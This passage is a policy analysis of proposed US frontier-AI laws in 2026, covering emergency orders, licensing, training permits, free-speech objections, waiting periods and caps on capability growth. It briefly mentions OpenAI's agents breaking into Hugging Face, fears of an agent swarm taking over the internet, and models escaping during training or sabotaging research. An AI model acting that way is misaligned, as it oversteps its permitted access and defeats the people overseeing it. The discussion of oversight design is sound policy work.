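1. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can also act without a referral.
2. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that developing, releasing or internally using the model poses a present or impending risk of a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
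3. The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately and lasts up to 45 days.
4. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary has to show adequate evidence for the order and must decide within 30 days of the request. Seven days after the decision, the provisional order lapses.
5. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one lapses, with written findings and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, with new findings each time.
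6. The developer can now challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then in the appeals court there. The order stays in force in the meantime unless a judge suspends it, and the judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

The Secretary must lift an order once the danger has passed, and has 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift one. Violating an order carries a fine of up to $10 million a day. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a year of maximum fines would be about 7% of revenue, which it might conceivably decide to pay. But anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, could also go to prison for up to ten years, a risk an executive is unlikely to accept.

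An order can apply to training and in-house use, which the 2026 release reviews mostly did not cover. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the restricted model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. A company therefore could not avoid the order by using the restricted model to generate its successor's training data.

A provisional order and one final order could together last 135 days. At its recent pace, METR's time horizon would grow about 2.3-fold in that time. A company that had to stop work for that long would fall well behind its competitors, but it could still train an unrelated model, and the orders would not slow other companies.

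The mere possibility of an order would probably not deter many training runs. Suppose a run costs C, and the model would earn 5C from customers and be worth another C as an in-house research tool. A threat to block only the release would not stop the run, because the model's in-house value covers the cost of training. If an order would eliminate both sources of value, the developer would still go ahead unless it thought the chance of an order was above five in six.

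A less conspicuous clause would make the emergency order the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to hold back a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June 2026, and Fable 5 had used enough training compute to fall under it, the Commerce Department could not have used export controls against the model on that ground. It might have given a different reason, such as keeping the model from foreign intelligence services. However, a provisional order could keep a model off the market for more than twice as long as the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable. During that time, courts could review the order only on constitutional grounds.

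The bill's biggest gap is its definition of a frontier model, which covers only models trained with at least 10^26 operations. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than that, so neither the audits nor the emergency orders would have applied to them. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, so as training became more efficient, more and more capable models would fall below it.

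### The revised FRONTIER and MONITOR

The July bill would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trahan's revised version from November does not displace stronger state laws. It still relies on IVOs and lacks binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not a sponsor of the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking.

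Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as part of what his office called a "major AI safety package". Of these bills, it most resembles drug approval. Developers of advanced models would need permission from a new regulator in the Commerce Department before releasing each model, and IVOs would test the models.

Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR in effect formalizes the Trump administration's current approach. Officials would step in at the same stage under MONITOR, but a model would stay off the market if they did not act, whereas now it can be released. A shortage of staff or an unclear test result would therefore cause delay.

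Such a delay would hardly slow the developer's own research unless the law also restricted in-house use. Hashim and colleagues consider a third bill, the SAFE AI Act, stronger than MONITOR, partly because it would have government evaluators test models before in-house use as well.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework in June. It would apply to developers of models above 10^25 operations that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Its coverage is considerably stricter than FRONTIER's. The framework suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make more sense. Developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would publish a review of the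 results.

The framework accepts that there should ultimately be some way to "block or deter" dangerous models, and lists options for legislators. An agency might fine a developer, bar it from deploying further models until it corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, the law could make the agency go to court for any of these remedies, with temporary measures for imminent dangers. It could also require the agency to rely on the developer's or evaluator's findings about the risk rather than its own assessment. These remedies apply to deployment. The framework would have developers assess the risks of in-house use, but it proposes no order to stop such use.

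In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that, under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, the lawyer who had worked on SB 1047, objected that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

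FRONTIER would let the government act first and defend its decision in court later, while Anthropic's draft would require a court win before the government could act. Under Anthropic's draft, weeks of litigation could be disastrous if a model really is about to help someone attack a power grid. Under FRONTIER, officials who are mistaken or have a grudge could impose a 45-day ban that seriously harms a company before any judge looks at the evidence. Anthropic had experienced something similar in June, and Hashim attributes the draft largely to the company's wish to protect itself from a capricious government.

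That experience does not explain why the draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk. Hashim says the draft's provisions on security and automated AI research are better than FRONTIER's. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the language on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would revise it.

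OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint falls well short of the licensing the company had advocated three years earlier. CAISI would evaluate models before release but could not block them, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement would therefore bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. The blueprint would also hold developers liable for severe harms, but the institute notes that it states this as a single principle and leaves others to develop a workable standard.

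| Proposal | Who or what needs a licence or approval | Who could stop a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Developers | Oversight body, through the developer's licence |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Nobody, but developers must disclose before deployment | Nobody, once the developer has disclosed |
| FRONTIER (July 2026) | Auditors | Commerce Secretary, with court review afterwards |
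| MONITOR (December 2026) | Each advanced model, before release | New Commerce Department regulator |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Nobody; evaluators certify themselves | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| OpenAI's blueprint (June 2026) | Nobody, but CAISI evaluates models | Nobody before release |

### Who is able to judge a model?

A common objection to licensing is that the government doesn't know enough to do it. FRONTIER's supporters see IVOs as the answer. The head of Fathom, a group that promotes IVOs, argued in a statement on Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law can, so legislators should create a competitive market of verifiers instead of trying to write perfect rules.

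The market for IVOs would have only a handful of customers, so an IVO that lost one by being strict might lose a fifth of its possible clients. The threat of losing its licence would encourage strictness, but FRONTIER would also shield IVOs from nearly all lawsuits if a catastrophe occurred. Anthropic's June framework suggests a better design, in which the government rates evaluators and randomly assigns the best ones to developers. The Institute for Security and Technology questions whether private assessors are needed. It thinks that with about five frontier developers to cover, government assessments could be faster and more independent.

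Better staff would not fix unreliable tests. Suppose officials value a model's benefits at $100 billion and the harm from a catastrophe at $10 trillion. The model passes FRONTIER's standard if the chance of catastrophe is below 1%, but no existing test can reliably distinguish a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance. Opponents can fairly say that a licence based on such tests would be arbitrary. Supporters can answer that developers already release models on the same poor evidence, and that someone has to bear the risk of a mistake. How much a law slows AI therefore depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. FRONTIER puts it on the government, so officials would normally have to allow a model when the evidence is uncertain. A licensing law that put it on the developer could hold models back until the tests became reliable.

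Licensing may also protect established companies from competition, because start-ups are less able to afford lawyers, evaluators and months without sales. FRONTIER largely avoids this problem by reserving its costliest duties for companies with billions in revenue. The problem is harder to avoid in a law that requires approval for every advanced model, because exempting small developers would also exempt any dangerous model they built.

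### Is a licence a prior restraint on speech?

The First Amendment protects free speech, and American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed this would endanger national security. If releasing a model counts as speech, a law that forbids release without a licence looks like a prior restraint, which courts usually strike down.

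The best precedent for this argument is a case about encryption. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed an export licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that source code was speech, because programmers use it to communicate ideas, and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules, so the decision never became binding precedent.

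Model weights have a weaker claim to being speech than source code does, because nobody can read billions of weights to learn what their author thinks, as programmers can with source code. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the government may regulate what code does even if the code is also speech. A model's answers are a separate matter, since users have a right to receive information. But in 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The law is unsettled, and a court might well treat a rule about weapons or hacking capability differently from one about a model's opinions.

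Disclosure requirements raise a related problem, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. The Trump administration has used this argument against the states. It told the Commerce Secretary to identify state AI laws that violate the amendment by compelling disclosure, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026).

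Even if courts treated a release as speech, they might allow licensing with strict safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, must go to court to keep a film off the screen, and must bear the burden of proof there. Anthropic's draft has a similar structure. FRONTIER's provisional order, with up to 45 days before ordinary court review, would be much harder to defend under that standard. A licensing law that made developers prove their models safe and let the review run for months would also be much harder to defend, and that kind of law is the most likely to delay releases.

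The objection is weaker against rules on earlier stages of development, because a company that trains a model, or has it write code for its own engineers, is not publishing anything. A court would probably find it easier to see a training run in a data centre as an industrial activity, though the company could argue that the rules interfere with the creation of future speech.

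## Permits before a large training run

A training permit would require developers to get government approval before they start training a large model. *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Center for AI Policy, 2024) contains a detailed design for such a system. The Center was an advocacy group in Washington, and its Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act was a model bill that legislators could borrow from.

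### How the Center's permits would have worked

The bill would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, headed by a presidential appointee. Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, goes through the text section by section and finds four tiers of AI systems:

| Tier | Which systems | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Under 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | Nothing |
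| Medium concern | At least 10^24 FLOP, but outside the higher tiers | Register the training plan, test every month, and stop and report if the system scores 80% on any of certain benchmarks |
| High concern | Systems with a capability that could pose major security risks, or at or very near the frontier | Get permits |
| Extremely high concern | The agency would define these within 12 months | Meet deployment rules that the agency would write within 30 months |

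A high-concern system needed separate permits for its hardware, its training, possession of its weights and its deployment. Each permit covered one system, and a company that wanted to add features not listed in its training permit had to apply again. Developers of tools for narrow tasks, such as weather forecasting or fraud detection, could use a form of less than two pages.

To get a training permit under the bill, a company would have to state the highest capabilities it was aiming for and explain why they were safe. It would also have to submit a compute budget, a schedule and a theory of how the model's capabilities would develop during training. It would need a plan for telling the government and, if necessary, halting the run if the model departed from the predictions, and it would have to guard against the model escaping during training. The agency would score all this, along with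 the company's resources, reputation and record of forecasting capabilities, but the bill didn't specify a passing score.

A panel of three randomly chosen reviewers would decide on each application within 60 days, although the bill allowed for the possibility that the agency would lack the staff to meet that deadline. The panel could approve the application, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for changes. A company could appeal a refusal to a standing board and then to the courts. Mowshowitz objected that companies got several chances to overturn a refusal, when the greater danger was a wrongful approval. Jules Robins, another reader of the bill, pointed out that a second official at the agency could contest decisions that were not cautious enough, which would partly address the problem.

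Anyone who trained a model after being refused a permit risked 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without applying for one was only a misdemeanour, so a company that expected a refusal had a reason not to apply.

The emergency powers could have slowed AI far more than the reviews could. The president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, or longer with Congress's consent. The government could then suspend permits, seize model weights, limit access to hardware or halt all frontier development. By comparison, an order under the FRONTIER Act would stop one model and its descendants, for 45 days at first. Mowshowitz disliked the idea of emergency rule but saw no better way to stop a dangerous system in time.

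### What became of the bill

The bill had no sponsors in Congress when it appeared, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in the forum post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that favours light regulation, called it the most authoritarian technology bill he had seen in his career. By July the Center had turned to cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protections. In *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024), it attributed this shift to the short election-year calendar and a divided Congress.

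In April 2025 the Center for AI Policy (2025) published a milder model bill. Developers would need a private audit and then a permit to deploy a frontier system, unless they had spent less than $1 billion on training. The announcement no longer mentioned a permit for training. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the Center later shut down for lack of funding.

The idea returned to Congress in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules for reviewing models. Accounts differ on what would follow the pause. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes federal approval before deployment and considers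 the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes a permit requirement for any work on advanced AI. The sponsors' summary mentions safe development as well as deployment, which fits Wilkins's account slightly better.

### What a refusal prevents

A developer barred from releasing a model can still use it in-house, and a thief can still copy it. Refusing a permit for the training run prevents both, because the model is never trained.

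A developer learns whether it will get a training permit before it pays for the run, so it risks little by applying, and uncertainty about the decision will deter few applications. A permit requirement slows development through review times and refusals, so an agency that approved every application quickly would hardly slow it.

Even a refusal leaves the company free to use its older models and its chips for smaller experiments, unless the law covers those too.

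### What counts as one training run?

The Center's bill measured compute in the "final training run". Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^23 operations, then trains it further with another 8 × 10^23. Each run falls below the bill's threshold of 10^24, but together they exceed it by 60%.

California's SB 53 counts such runs together. New York's bill, as it stood in 2025, also covered distillation, or training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs (Future of Privacy Forum, *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2025).

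Counting all the compute used to train and update a model works for a disclosure law but causes problems for a permit law. If a permit is required at 10^26 operations and a model has already used 9.9 × 10^25, the first weekly update of 10^24 operations would reach the threshold. From then on, every update would need permission, though each adds only about 1% to the total, and a 60-day review would make weekly updates impossible.

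A permit could instead cover a compute budget for a model and everything built from it, so the developer would reapply only when the budget ran out. The Center's bill already called for a budget. Officials would have to approve a programme of work knowing that its details would change.

Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to count, because much of the computing involves having the model attempt tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use. A law that left out this compute would miss large gains in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

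Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count all substantial computing that improves AI capabilities as a capabilities activity, preferring to include too much rather than too little. They consider counting everything an AI company does, which would be even simpler, but want to leave companies free to spend computing on safety research and on serving outside users. Dean and Larsen likewise limit the share of a company's computing that goes to capabilities research, which avoids having to define a run. But under both approaches, officials would regulate a company's whole research effort rather than judge one proposed model.

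Efficiency gains also make any fixed threshold outdated. In 2024, Mowshowitz thought a threshold of 10^24 operations was too low. But with sixfold gains each year, 10^24 operations would achieve by late 2026 what took about 10^26 when the bill appeared. The bill required the agency to review its thresholds for high-concern systems every year.

### Judging a model that doesn't exist yet

Developers can predict some things about a model before they train it. They train a series of small models with the same recipe, plot the pre-training loss against compute, and extend the curve. A common form is

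L = E + A / C^b

where L is the loss, C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of computing can get below, and A and b come from fitting the small runs. Kaplan confirms that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training.

But a permit office needs to know whether the finished model could help someone build a weapon or would escape its developer's control, and the predicted loss doesn't show either. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a developer could game the measure, for example by building an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z and so predicted ordinary text badly.

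Officials who relied on past trends would also have made badly wrong predictions in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's published figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI may have seen the improvement coming in its own experiments, so this doesn't refute predictions from small runs, but an agency would depend heavily on the applicant's private data. Trends in capability are no more reliable. Epoch AI found strong evidence that three of four capability measures had accelerated, and attributed this to reasoning models.

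Tests of smaller or older models provide more direct evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes tests in which developers may have novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack with and without a model's help. Developers can't run this test on an untrained model, but testing its predecessor is informative if the predecessor already helps novices a lot. Officials learn much less if it doesn't, because the larger model may still be able to help them.

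Officials could approve a training run in stages, testing saved copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, and releasing the next part of the compute budget after each test. With four checkpoints and a week per test, the run would take four weeks longer if the chips stood idle during testing. If training continues during the tests, the run loses no time, but officials are always testing an out-of-date version.

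Early checkpoints can also look harmless because the model has not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The last test therefore has to come near the end of training, when the company can already use most of the model's capabilities internally and the weights are worth stealing. Staged permits provide better evidence but give up part of the advantage of deciding before training.

The Center's bill handled the uncertainty sensibly by combining forecasts with a plan for halting. A company that forecast low capabilities to win approval would risk having to stop partway through the run, while one that forecast high capabilities would have to explain why they were safe. This works only if the agency is willing to halt a run that has already cost a great deal of money.

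### How much time a 90-day review would add

Senator Mitt Romney's 2024 AI safety bill included a 90-day review of models awaiting deployment, according to *New Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Create Federal AI Safety Office*. If a 90-day review were required before training instead, its effect would depend on what the developer is allowed to do while it waits.

A hypothetical company needs 60 days to prepare a training run and 120 days to train the model. It has one data centre, which can train only one model at a time. Without a permit law, it prepares each run while the previous model trains. The table gives days since the company began preparing its first run.

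| Rule | First model finished | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No permit | Day 180 | Day 300 | Day 420 |
| Company may prepare the next run and apply early | Day 270 | Day 390 | Day 510 |
| Same, but it revises each plan after the previous model is finished and must reapply | Day 270 | Day 480 | Day 690 |
| Company may not prepare the next run until the current one ends | Day 270 | Day 540 | Day 810 |

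If the company can apply early, it loses 90 days once and then keeps its old pace. With METR's time horizon doubling about every 110 days, the company's best model at any time would have a horizon about 43% shorter than it would without the delay, and that percentage would not grow. If the company is not allowed to prepare, it finishes a model every 270 days instead of every 120.

Under the Center's bill, the most realistic case may be that the company has to reapply, because developers learn from each model and want to change the next one. An agency could shorten the resulting delay by letting developers amend a permit without starting again.

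These figures probably overstate the loss of capability. The company could keep improving its methods while it waited, so each model would be a bigger step than under the old schedule. Lorica notes that Anthropic raised this problem about limits on pre-training. On the other hand, real companies move faster than the invented one. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) dates the release of its successor, Astra, to 3 September. The 56 days between the two releases are shorter than the review.

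### Would permits protect the leaders?

The Center's scoring system gave the companies already ahead an advantage. A start-up has no record of forecasting the capabilities of frontier models, and may have little reputation. Mowshowitz worried that officials could use their discretion to shut out newcomers, or to deny a permit to someone they disliked, such as Elon Musk. Developers of open models would have had particular trouble getting permission to deploy their models, since they can't monitor or shut down copies that other people have downloaded.

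Even milder proposals attract this suspicion. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block dangerous deployments. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In November, Amodei went further and proposed letting the government block risky training.

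Supporters can reply that permits hold back the leaders first, because companies far from the frontier don't need them. The Center's bill offered fee exemptions and support for small businesses, and its 2025 successor exempted developers below $1 billion in training costs. Romney's bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, said that new requirements should not bar new entrants. Published scoring rules would help newcomers without exempting anyone, because newcomers could at least see what they had to prove.

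### Would training move abroad?

A commenter on the forum copy of *RTFB* complained that the Center's bill treated America as the only country with real computers, and expected places with less regulation to pull ahead. The bill partly addressed the problem of companies moving their data centres abroad by requiring a separate permit for deployment. A company that trained a model overseas would still have needed the agency's approval before selling it to Americans.

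That wouldn't restrain a foreign developer that could do without American customers. Sanders and Casar would pursue international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence from being developed elsewhere. Chip controls are more effective when frontier training needs a very large number of chips. backslashN took Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute as bad news for this approach, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models.

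## Waiting periods and limits on the rate of progress

Two proposals from late 2026 would limit how fast models improve, rather than decide on one training run at a time as a permit office does. On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a legal waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successor. Two days later, three members of Congress released a draft law that would let the government limit the growth of AI capabilities.

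### Amodei's plan

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building new models. And after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026, Amodei argued, there was plenty to study, and even "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

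*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a federal law based on five principles. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, who summarizes the principles:

- Developers would assess a model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it in-house, as well as at release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
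- The government or licensed private testers would test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees, as supervisors do in some banks.
- Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not kept up.

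Amodei still rejects a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that companies can build it safely.

The waiting period would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could increase it substantially. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the full passage, in which Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have used AI for years to write code that filters training data. At the other, a model would build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, which Amodei thinks no company should allow. The waiting period is meant to separate these extremes, but it depends on the model's age rather than how much of the work AI does, so a company could hand all its research to a model that had completed the wait.

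Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version of the wait. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable, though safety and security staff can use it during that time. The company also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January or later, to improve alignment and protect its weights from theft. Parekh adds that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so the company could drop them.

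### How much time a wait costs

A 60-day wait does not delay the next model by 60 days, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose the new model lets a company do research r times as fast as its predecessor does. During a wait of D days, the company gets through D days of work at the old speed. With the new model, the same work would have taken D/r days. The time lost in each generation is therefore

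delay = D − D/r = D(1 − 1/r)

If r is 1.5, a 75-day wait causes a delay of 25 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait causes a delay of about 5 days. The table lists the delay in days for other values.

| Speed-up from the new model (r) | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 75-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| 2 | 7 | 30 | 38 | 45 |
| 5 | 11 | 48 | 60 | 72 |

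These numbers are illustrative, and an r of 1.5 may well be too high for the models of late 2026. One estimate based on METR's study of Anthropic is that all AI assistance together makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without it. If a single new model raised that figure from 1.5 to 1.7, r would be only 1.13, and a 75-day wait would delay progress by about nine days. Anthropic's six-week pre-training delay probably slows progress more than its 14-day wait. Even at an r of 1.5, the 14-day wait would have to apply to nine generations of models to delay progress as much as a one-time loss of 42 days, although researchers can recover some of those 42 days by improving their methods in the meantime.

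The delay grows as AI takes over more of the research, because each new model then makes a bigger difference. Suppose models became so good at research that a company could build a new one in ten days, and each worked five times as fast as the last. Without the newest model, ten days of work would take at least 50. Amodei has this situation in mind when he compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would slow progress only a little today, but much more during an explosive acceleration. If researchers are limited mainly by computing power, however, a better model speeds them up only a little, so even a long wait delays them little.

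Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI. A 60-day wait for every new AI model delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Both delays are much shorter than the year or two Amodei hoped for in September. If each generation of models added 25 days of delay, a one-year delay would take about 15 generations.

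A much longer wait would slow progress more. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training perhaps nine months earlier. At the pace METR estimates, a 60-day-old model has about two-thirds of the newest model's time horizon, while a nine-month-old model has less than a fifth. A longer wait would also delay the point at which models are capable enough to sabotage research or align their successors to themselves.

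### When does a wait start, and for which models?

Amodei's waiting period would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", but someone has to decide which models those are. Under Anthropic's voluntary version, the company itself decides whether a model advances the frontier. A law that also let developers decide would give them an incentive to call each new model a minor update.

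annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, offers a more detailed design. The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights of a saved copy of the model. It can then use that copy only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. The rule would apply to any model substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. A company that wrongly claimed an exemption would pay a penalty.

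Comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait closes a loophole. Suppose the wait applies to any model at least 10% better than the previous one. A company could make five updates of 9% each and end up with a model 54% better without ever waiting. If each update is compared with the last model that waited, the second update triggers a wait.

The starting date of a waiting period matters as much as its length. If a 90-day wait starts with the first saved copy in a 120-day training run, it ends before training does and adds no delay. Starting it with the finished copy adds the full 90 days. annawang would require a separate wait for each copy, but would let the developer keep training the weights in the meantime. Blocking training as well would encourage developers to save fewer copies for testing. Their methods would also keep improving during the wait, so the next run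 could produce a bigger jump in capability.

In an emergency, the auditor could release one particular copy early to deal with a model that was already causing damage.

Exempting safety work also means that someone has to enforce the distinction between safety work and capabilities research. Engineers who use a new model to find a bug in their training software may improve both security and capabilities. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log the model, user and purpose of each use of computing, and they think auditors could use these records to check that a waiting model isn't used for capabilities research. The auditors would still have to judge whether tasks labelled "safety" were actually safety work.

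### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act on 19 November. On 2 December, Targeted News Service carried their announcement of the discussion draft, a text that legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill.

Hashim and colleagues call the draft the first bill to deal directly with pacing and recursive self-improvement. It would let CAISI require developers to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into building them. CAISI could also require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim thinks these powers together would let CAISI in effect ban fully automated AI research, which a waiting period alone would not do.

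The draft gives CAISI these powers but does not write the limits into law. CAISI could leave the powers unused or set bounds tight enough to delay every leading company. The draft's wording also appears to have companies specify the bounds themselves. If so, the effect would depend largely on whether CAISI could reject bounds that were too loose.

Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before in-house use or release. Amodei's September essay also called for evaluators inside companies, but from outside organizations such as METR, and Anthropic has since begun working with some. Either kind of evaluator could see how a company's researchers use a model, which would be hard for an agency to learn by testing it from outside. Under the SAFE AI Act, models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release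 of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft also makes developers liable for some of the harm their models do to others.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Under the outline, states could adopt stronger rules.

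The emergency power would be available almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the bill's other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Even if Congress had passed the draft on the day it appeared, those measures would have started in June 2028. By then, the time horizon that METR measures would have grown about 32-fold at its recent pace. Hashim considers this delay the bill's biggest problem. The bill could have included a simple interim rule, such as a fixed waiting period, to cover the time an agency needs to hire evaluators and write standards.

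### Measuring a limit on growth

To enforce a bound on capabilities, CAISI would need a score that rises as models become more capable. Lifland and colleagues suggest using both the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and private tests that developers can't prepare for.

If the law let a company's best score rise by only 10 points a year, the 22-point step from OpenAI's GPT-4o to o3 would have taken at least 2.2 years. If a company's new model came a year after its last one and scored 15 points higher, the company would have to shelve it for another six months. The limit would work like a waiting period that gets longer with the size of the jump. During the wait, someone could steal the shelved model or secretly use it. A 3-point error in measuring the score would also make the wait wrong by more than three months.

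Developers normally want high scores because they attract customers. Under a growth bound they would want low scores, and could get them by testing a model without its best tools or before the last stage of reinforcement learning. Private tests don't solve this unless the evaluators also control how the model is set up, which is another reason to put evaluators inside the company.

A model might also gain only a few points on an overall score and yet be far better at AI research, which is the change that matters most. CAISI could measure r more directly by giving the old and new models the same research problems. Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* describes an experiment that could be the basis for such a test. Anthropic's models spent five to seven days proposing and testing ideas on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human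 researchers given a similar amount of time. However, one problem is too few for a legal standard, and success on it may not carry over to building a better model.

CAISI would also have to choose between limiting each company's growth and limiting the industry's. If it compared each model with the same company's previous one, a company that had fallen behind could not lawfully catch up quickly. If it compared each model with the best in the industry, only the leaders would have to slow down, and the others could catch up.

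Inputs are easier to measure than capabilities. Dean and Larsen estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's computing from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway form of recursive self-improvement, by a year. That is nearly three times the delay that Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait. Dean and Larsen concede that basic auditing would not be robust enough against a company determined to cheat, but extra checks could reduce the error to about 6%. Efficiency gains would still loosen any input limit over time, so officials would have to measure capabilities anyway to know when to tighten it.

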